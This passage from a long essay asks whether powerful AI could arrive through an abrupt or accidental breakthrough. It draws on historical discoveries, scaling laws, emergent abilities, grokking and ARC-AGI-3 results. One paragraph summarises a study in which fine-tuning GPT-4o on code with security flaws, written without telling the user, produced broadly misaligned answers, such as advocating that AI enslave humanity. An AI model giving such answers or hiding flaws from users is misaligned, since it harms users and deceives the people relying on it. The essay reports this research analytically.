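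Another commenter rejects the whole exercise, arguing that with enough digging, someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly, even for the Industrial Revolution or the spread of the coronavirus. The change may still feel sudden to the people affected. The commenter doubts, for example, that progress in large ships seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

Steam engines became more efficient over many decades, but the early ones were practical only for pumping water out of coal mines, and they weren't good enough for transport until around 1800. A horse breeder who tracked their efficiency would have had little warning that they would compete with horses.

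This objection is right that smooth progress on a measure doesn't guarantee a gradual effect. The measure is still useful, because somebody who had followed the efficiency of engines would have been better prepared than somebody who watched only the price of horses. The AI Impacts data are best read as evidence about how predictable technical progress is. They are much weaker evidence about how suddenly it will affect people who aren't paying attention.

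### What makes a find lucky

Serendipity usually means an unexpected and valuable discovery. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) distinguishes four types, based on whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and what sort of problem they solved.

- **Walpolian:** researchers look for one thing and solve a different problem. In 1943, investigators checking whether an explosion of mustard gas was an enemy attack noticed that the exposed soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, which led to modern chemotherapy.
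- **Mertonian:** researchers solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.
- **Bushian:** researchers with no particular problem in mind solve one that already exists. Yaqub puts X-rays here.
- **Stephanian:** researchers with no particular problem in mind find something that solves a later problem. In 1903 a chemist dropped a flask and saw that a dried film inside held the broken glass together. He later read about injuries from car windows and made safety glass.

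Yaqub collected 118 examples of lucky finds, starting from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton. They show how varied such finds are but not how common, since people rarely record the accidents that lead nowhere. Merton thought many of the stories were exaggerated or even legends.

Copeland (2019), in *On serendipity in science*, argues that a lucky observation becomes a discovery only if other people and circumstances allow somebody to develop it. In the 1950s, for example, two scientists separately noticed that injections of the enzyme papain made their rabbits' ears flop. Both were surprised and curious. One followed it up and discovered how papain affects cartilage, while the other went on to different research.

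An accident also helped Barry Marshall grow the bacterium that causes most stomach ulcers, but only because he already had a reason to look for it. His colleague, the pathologist Robin Warren, had seen it in tissue samples at a time when doctors believed that nothing could live in the stomach. Marshall tried for months to grow it, but the laboratory threw out any dish that showed no growth after two days. Over a long Easter weekend, the staff left the dishes for five days, and the bacteria grew.

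### X-rays, penicillin and fission

In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating experiments with electrical discharges in glass vacuum tubes. He had covered a tube with black card, but a chemically coated screen nearby began to glow. Röntgen had found a new kind of radiation that could pass through flesh. The tubes, high-voltage coils and photographic plates were already standard laboratory equipment, and the discovery needed little luck beyond having a screen in the right place. Physicists in Philadelphia had made an X-ray photograph by accident in 1890, but they didn't realise what it was until they heard about Röntgen's work.

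Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident and published at the end of December 1895. Within weeks, doctors were using them to find needles and bullets. The discovery spread this quickly because laboratories in many countries already had the equipment to produce X-rays. A hardware overhang in AI would be similar, in that the computers needed to exploit a new algorithm would already be in place.

Penicillin took much longer. In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it had died. Copeland lists other coincidences, including an open door to a stairwell and a spell of weather at the right temperatures. But Fleming also ran a laboratory and had colleagues who knew his work, whereas hardly anybody noticed when the French student Ernest Duchesne described the healing effects of a related mould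 in an 1897 thesis.

Fleming couldn't turn the mould into a medicine. A team at Oxford did so over a decade later and treated its first patient in February 1941. By June 1942 the United States had made just enough penicillin for ten patients. Another chance find, a mouldy cantaloupe that the laboratory assistant Mary Hunt spotted at a local market, improved production. But she found it during a deliberate search, for which the laboratory had been sent hundreds of other samples from far away. By the invasion of Normandy in June 1944, nearly sixteen years after Fleming's observation, American factories had produced 2.3 million doses.

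Even then, the effect on syphilis was gradual. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds no discontinuity in American deaths from the disease equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest departure from the trend equaled five years of progress, and it came around 1940, before penicillin was available. The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 percent of patients who completed it. But it took about a year, compared with about eight days for penicillin, and could be seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course.

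However, deaths are a slow measure of a cure. Peterman and Kidd report in *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* that untreated syphilis killed about 10 percent of patients within 40 years, and that late complications were still common in the 1950s. Many of the people who died in 1950 had caught the disease decades earlier. Even a sudden, perfect cure would have reduced deaths gradually, so the lack of a discontinuity is better evidence of penicillin's effect on the population than of how good the drug was.

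The discovery of nuclear fission was less of an accident than that of penicillin. In 1934 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium might have broken into large pieces, but few people took this seriously. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann looked for radium in uranium they had exposed to neutrons, but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

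Yaqub quotes a 1963 article in *Science* that described the experiment's result as "certain to be important, whatever it was". Hahn and Strassmann were investigating a good question with the right equipment, and only the answer was a surprise. The physicist Leo Szilard had already applied for a patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, so other physicists had a use for the discovery as soon as they heard of it.

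The first bomb exploded in July 1945, six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. According to Grace, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equaled almost 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took a deliberate project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

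The three discoveries took weeks, years and over a decade to have large effects. The difference depended on how much people still had to build, not on how lucky the discoveries were. By the same reasoning, an accidental discovery in AI would spread quickly if it ran on chips that companies already owned, and slowly if it needed new factories.

### An experiment that overshot

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million tons, two and a half times as much.

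The error came from the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, about 60 percent of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and released more neutrons. The additional fusion then caused more fission in the bomb's uranium casing.

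Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died later that year. The safety plans had relied on the predicted yield, so a physics mistake that made the weapon more powerful also made the precautions inadequate.

Castle Bravo was a large surprise but only a small jump, because it raised the record by less than half from the 10.4 million tons of an American test in 1952. The designers' predictions for other bombs in the 1954 series were wrong in both directions. One bomb produced 11 million tons instead of the expected 4 million, while another produced only about a tenth of its predicted yield.

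An AI company could make the same kind of mistake. It might train a model somewhat larger than its last one, expect a modest improvement, and plan its safety measures accordingly. The model's abilities could then exceed the forecast by a dangerous margin without breaking the long-run trend. This kind of mistake is most likely in a deliberate programme, because such a programme already has the money, materials and expertise to make something powerful.

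### When several people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in which different people made the same discovery or invention at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Such cases suggest that discoveries don't depend mainly on rare individuals or lucky moments. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools, somebody is almost certain to take the next step.

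Merton later examined 264 cases, including 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. He argued that independent discovery is the normal pattern and that records understate it, because scientists who learn that someone else has beaten them often drop the work without publishing.

Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over a line that others can monitor, is a more recent example. Many experts doubted it was possible, but within a few years in the 1970s, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, the student Ralph Merkle, and the team of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman all found ways to do it.

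One reason for caution is Susan Cozzens's suggestion, mentioned by Yaqub, that scientists partly create simultaneous discoveries when they settle disputes over credit by agreeing that two rather different findings were the same. Simultaneous discovery also doesn't mean that every discovery is inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each pick at random from a thousand apples. By chance, about 368 apples would be picked by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three, which is fairly close to Merton's figures for doubles and triples, but another 368 would be picked by nobody.

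Price's model suggests that both sides are partly right. Preconditions largely determine what people can discover in a given decade, but luck affects who makes a discovery and when, and a fair number of possible discoveries can go unmade for years. So Byrnes could be right that a powerful, brain-like method is already within reach and nobody has found it. But whoever finds one probably won't be the only one to have it for long, unless they can keep it secret or it gives them an overwhelming advantage first.

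### Was anybody aiming at the ten large jumps?

The table shows what people were trying to achieve in each of AI Impacts' ten large, robust cases.

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years ahead of trend | What people were trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | About 8,500 | Build a colossal royal tomb |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Build a giant ship for voyages to the Far East |
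| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | Send messages quickly |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | Send messages quickly and reliably |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Shell Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Cross without landing and win a prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | Connect New York and New Jersey |
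| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 6,800 | Build a far more powerful bomb |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Reach another continent with a warhead |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | Find a material that works at higher temperatures |

All ten jumps came from deliberate efforts, and in most of them people wanted roughly the result they got. This is evidence that large jumps don't usually come from accidents, but it is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts measures a jump only if the record has at least two earlier points, so its method is likely to miss accidents that open a new field. X-rays, for example, gave people an ability they had never had, so there was no earlier trend to break.

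Of the possible direct causes of a jump, a result that nobody sought has the least support. An unexpected result about uranium made nuclear weapons possible, but people then had to work deliberately for years to produce the jump. The lucky finds behind X-rays, penicillin and fission also revealed something that nature already contained. Fleming's mould, for example, was already making an antibiotic. A program that became generally intelligent while learning to lay out computer chips would be a much stranger accident, because the experiment would have to create the intelligence as well as reveal it.

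There is more historical support for accidents in which people get far more than they expected from something they were trying to do. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and within about a year others had searched related materials and reached 93 kelvin. The Castle Bravo nuclear test is another example, although its yield exceeded the prediction by much more than it exceeded the previous record. A dangerous surprise in AI is therefore most likely to come from a deliberate attempt to build stronger systems.

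Advances are also often side effects of work toward another goal. The German army wanted range from the Paris Gun, and its shells had to climb 25 miles to travel that far. The first pilots to cross the Atlantic non-stop mainly needed endurance, but they also broke the speed record. Medicine has many similar cases, such as minoxidil, a drug for high blood pressure that turned out to regrow hair.

Grace's data suggest that a product's secondary features jump more often than its overall performance does. The 16 trends in such features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This fits Christiano's argument that traits can change abruptly when nobody is selecting for them. If AI follows the same pattern, the abilities developers measure and compete on should improve fairly smoothly, and the jumps should come in abilities nobody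 was trying to improve.

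## Do abilities appear abruptly when models are trained?

Nobody can rerun the history of the telegraph to see how likely its jump was. But researchers can train the same kind of AI model hundreds of times, at different sizes, and save copies during training, which makes machine learning a better place to look for abrupt changes.

The behaviour of an LLM depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During pretraining, usually the longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 percent means a loss of 0.69, and 1 percent means 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over trillions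 of tokens. Afterwards, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's average loss to the resources that went into training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is the compute, as long as they divided it well between a bigger model and more training. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a fuller version in 2022:

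*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Companies can use these curves to plan. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

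But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so you can't tell from it what the model can do. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model went from failing at sums to getting them all right, and its loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.00003. An ability could therefore appear abruptly without visibly changing the loss curve. The GPT-4 report also describes a trend that reversed. On a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

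### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, made the best-known case that some abilities are emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. On an arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. The review *Emergence* (2025) traces the paper's general idea, that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind, to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different*.

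Whether an ability counts as emergent depends partly on which models people have tried. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which everyone had used only large models. Those models would have the same abilities, but nobody would know that small models lacked them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If only an exact match counts, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two harsh scoring methods. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement was smooth. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities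 abruptly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the mathematics. Suppose a model's skill is *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is its scale, and the model passes a test only when *z* is above a threshold *τ*. As scale increases, the skill grows gradually, but the test result changes from fail to pass at a single point.

Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then completes the task with probability *p*³⁰. At 90 percent accuracy per step, it succeeds 4 percent of the time. At 95 percent it succeeds 21 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 74 percent of the time. As accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, the length of task the model can finish half the time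 grows from about 7 steps to 69, which may partly explain why METR's time horizons grow so quickly.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Somebody who needs a working program gets little use from one that is 29/30 correct, so the model's usefulness really does jump. Researchers can anticipate this by measuring accuracy per step, or by fitting *a* and *b* on small models and calculating the scale at which *z* will pass *τ*, but they have to know which ability to measure. The independence assumption is also crude, because models can notice and repair some of their own mistakes.

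### Do any jumps survive fairer scoring?

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this reply on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one English and one Chinese. The researchers rescored saved copies of their models using two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. Like ordinary accuracy, both measures started to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, so harsh scoring did not cause the tipping point. Someone who already knew that level might still be able to predict the tipping point by using scaling laws to forecast the loss.

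Luck may also matter. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details such as the starting weights. When tested on adding longer numbers than those in training, the runs fell into two clusters, one much better than the other. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers also found support for this in language models, by resetting parts of two small Qwen models and retraining them with 80 seeds.

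On this account, a larger model is more likely to acquire an ability, but the ability doesn't appear at a fixed size. For example, 10 percent of training runs might succeed at one size and 90 percent at a much larger size. Average performance would rise gradually, even though each run either had the ability or lacked it. The experiments behind this account are some of the best support for accidental breakthroughs, because a company usually trains its largest model only once, and a lucky run could put it well ahead of the trend. However, they used small networks and fairly narrow tasks.

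Scores on broad tests appear to rise more smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study that reanalysed the scores of 1,186 publicly available models on six well-known tests, and of 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition. Pooling so many different models may partly explain this, but scores on a test that draws on hundreds of skills should also rise gradually if each skill appears at a different point. The same reasoning would apply to general intelligence, which draws on a great many skills.

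Forecasts of particular abilities remain much weaker than forecasts of loss. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one. Charlie Snell and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the shift to estimate the scale at which it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss had spanned a factor of ten thousand.

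### Grokking

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations with some entries missing. After about 1,000 steps, a network could give every answer it had trained on but almost none of the missing ones, so it had memorised those answers without learning the rule. Researchers would often stop training at this point. After about 100,000 steps, its accuracy on the missing entries started to climb, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

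*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, had accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Barry Marshall's stomach bacteria had similarly grown because laboratory staff left his dishes over a long weekend.

Neel Nanda and colleagues investigated what happens during the long wait in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They analyzed a small network that had learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, much as people add hours on a clock. The network represented each number as a set of angles and combined the angles using trigonometry. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the method was present in each copy of the network saved earlier in training.

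The network memorised its training examples during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the general method, but its test performance stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. The training also penalised large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorisation did. The network therefore lost the memorised answers, and its test performance rose sharply only after that.

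Internal measures can therefore warn of a jump before any test reveals it. But Nanda's team knew what to look for only because it had already worked out how the finished network did addition, so nobody could have used these measures to predict that method. Nobody has such a complete account of how an LLM writes software, for example. Grokking also typically involves thousands of passes through a tiny dataset, whereas LLMs are trained on most of their text a few times at most.

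Ordinary language models go through at least one comparable change. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that, early in training, models form small circuits that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what followed it. While these circuits form, the loss curve has a visible bump, and the model quickly gets much better at using earlier text. The loss is a continuous measure, so harsh scoring can't explain the change.

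### Results that surprised the researchers

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use "emergent" both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. Abilities of the second kind are closer to accidents, and they can develop gradually.

GPT-3's few-shot learning is an example. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They put usually 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its weights. The largest model got two-digit additions right every time and three-digit additions right about 80 percent of the time. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right only about half the time and did far worse on longer ones.

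OpenAI had trained the models only to predict text, so few-shot learning was a side effect. GPT-2 had shown weaker signs of it, and OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to see whether scale would strengthen it, so it wasn't a complete surprise. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that some supposedly emergent abilities break down into memory, knowledge of language, and the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. A single one of these can therefore make many other abilities seem to appear together.

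In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported another side effect of training in a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, rewarding correct final answers and the right format but providing no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. Its answers also became much longer, and it started going back over its earlier steps and trying other approaches. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment".

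Later work made this look less new. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the pretrained model already checked itself in some answers, before any reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions that had also been trained by reinforcement learning, allowing each model many attempts per problem. The models with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the pretrained models solved at least as many problems. In these cases, reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made rare successes common. That was still very useful, because people usually want one good answer to a question.

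*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes a clearer case of a result that nobody sought. The team had been studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as dangerous advice or recommendations that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

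The researchers also trained one model on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but in examples where the user asked for it, such as for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The deception implied by the original examples seems to matter.

The fine-tuning changed what GPT-4o did with the abilities it already had, without making it more capable. This could be worse for safety than an unexpected gain in ability, because a company might test whether a coding model writes better code and never think to ask it about humanity.

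### ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic recent rise in a test score came in 2026. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal for themselves. The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. According to the paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model at the time scored 0.5 percent.

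| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (on easier public games) |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change". The foundation had used similar words in December 2024 about results on an earlier test of visual puzzles. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to raise their best score on that test from 0 to 5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's o3 model then scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute.

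Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the scoring. To score a level, the test divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 percent, at which point the test cuts it off. Later levels also count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. If a model took five times as many actions as the human to finish the first level of every game, and then got stuck, its total score would be about 0.27 percent, which is in the range of the scores from March.

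The early models did understand parts of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 runs from the spring. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth action that one control rotated a container, and by its sixth it saw another control pour paint. It never combined these observations into a plan, and it scored zero. Learning to combine them could therefore be the next improvement, and could raise the score greatly.

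The test setup also made a large difference. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. The average human tester scored an estimated 48 percent.

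François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted this kind of change. He objects to software that contains knowledge of the test but not to general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Reasoning effort, or how much a model works through a problem before acting, mattered mainly when the setup was poor. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort and 62.7 percent at maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored 96.7 percent even with effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

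The size of the improvement depends on the test setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had less than two months earlier. When both models had better memory, the ratio was less than three, although it would probably have been larger if OpenAI had tested Sol on the harder private games. The widely shared comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 percent gives a ratio of almost thirteen because it compares Astra with better memory to Sol on the standard setup.

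Even so, the models did get much better. Claude Opus 5 beat five public games that no model had beaten before (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game's rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Astra's successor gained less than eight points on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

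It is harder to tell how general the improvement was. TNW notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts reports of a genuine advance but says the key question is how robust the new ability is. The foundation itself says the result isn't proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

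Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the two earlier tests, whether deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned it in the prompt.

Weaker models show how steep the change is. In ARC Prize's published results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2 (83.9 and 81.7 percent), but 72.44 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. These results mix different setups, which could account for some of the gap.

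Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks most like rapid improvement in steps, which the scoring and setup made more dramatic. Models from two companies raised the best score on the standard setup four times in eight months. Nobody can say how many years of earlier progress this was worth, because the test had no earlier results. But a government that checked the scores only in March and September would have seen AI go from almost complete failure to better than most people.

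### Abilities that lie unused

OpenAI's two settings let GPT-5.6 Sol use an ability it already had. Researchers have been finding such unused abilities in LLMs for years. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised an OpenAI model's score on one set from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Anyone with access to the model could have added those words from the day it came out.

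Tools can have just as large an effect. In one game described in *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent inside software that researchers had written to help models play. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using software that Nvidia built. Small models benefit too. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running code. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. These results are weaker evidence of general intelligence because people designed the systems around the test.

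Developers tend to take the best techniques applied from outside a model, such as prompting methods, and build them into later models. *ARC-AGI-3* traces one example from step-by-step prompting of GPT-3, through internal projects at OpenAI, to o1, the company's first reasoning model. Anyone who tried step-by-step prompting early would have had some warning of what later models could do.

An unused ability resembles a hardware overhang because the expensive work of building data centres and training the model is already done. A good prompt can then spread to every user within hours. A breakthrough could plausibly happen by accident this way, since the person who finds the prompt may have no connection to the company that trained the model. Safety tests can also miss dangerous abilities if the testers use worse tools than the model's eventual users will.

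A sudden gain may also come only from repairing a fault. In November 2026, a report spread that GPT-6 Astra had raised the mathematics score of a small Qwen model from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by editing 0.016 percent of its weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that on 93 percent of the problems, the original model had repeated itself until it ran out of space. The unedited model already scored between 44 and 52 percent with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default.

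How much anyone can gain this way depends on what the model has already learned in training. When GPT-6 Astra edited a small Google model that rarely got stuck in loops, the small model's mathematics score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 failed completely at another ARC-AGI-3 game, with or without the software that had helped it greatly elsewhere.

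## Could a search hit on an intelligence that nobody designed?

The surprises in trained models came from systems people had built to learn. An older idea is that intelligence might arise on its own in any system that is large and complicated enough. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s short story *Dial F for Frankenstein*, satellites have just joined the world's telephone exchanges into one network when every telephone rings at once. Engineers compare the exchanges' switches to the neurons in a brain and conclude that the network has woken up.

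In Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf considers whether intelligence could emerge from the internet without anyone designing it. He admits this sounds like "throwing a bunch of spare parts in a box" and hoping for a bicycle, but he thinks the internet is more orderly than that. It had about 15 billion active connections when he wrote, and many of the programs running on it were designed to find patterns in data. Scharf says nobody knows whether a strong AI could emerge from this.

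Size alone doesn't explain why a network's parts would become arranged in a way that produces intelligence. A telephone exchange connects calls equally well whether or not the network can think, so nothing pushes the network towards thinking. The pattern-finding programs on the internet are a better candidate for unplanned intelligence, but each keeps only the patterns that help with its own task, such as ranking search results. The chance of an unplanned intelligence therefore depends on whether the parts come together by luck alone or through a process that keeps useful partial results.

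### The odds for blind search

Any program can be written as a string of bits, or ones and zeros. If you choose *n* bits by tossing a coin, the probability of getting one particular *n*-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. For a 1,000-bit program, about the length of 125 characters of text, the odds are roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10³⁵.

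Usually more than one program can do a job. If *K* of the 2ⁿ possible *n*-bit programs work, the chance of success on each try is *K*/2ⁿ, as if only *n* − log₂ *K* bits had to be right. A large *K* can raise the chance enormously and still leave it too small. If 10²⁰⁰ different 1,000-bit programs were intelligent, the chance of hitting one on each try would be about 1 in 10¹⁰¹.

A hopeless search can become easy if it can keep the parts it has already got right. Finding a single 200-bit target blindly takes about 2²⁰⁰ tries, or 10⁶⁰. If the target splits into ten 20-bit pieces, and a test shows when each piece is right, then each piece takes about 2²⁰ tries, or roughly a million, and all ten take about ten million.

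The widest gap between steps largely determines how many tries a search needs. Suppose 100 of the 200 bits are useless until every one of them is right, while the other 100 can be found in five separate pieces of 20 bits each. The five small pieces take about five million tries altogether, and the large one takes about 10³⁰. If general intelligence works only when complete, as the missing-part view of AGI implies, a search by trial and error has no partial success to keep. People might still get across the gap by understanding the problem, as engineers often do.

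### Does intelligence have useful intermediate steps?

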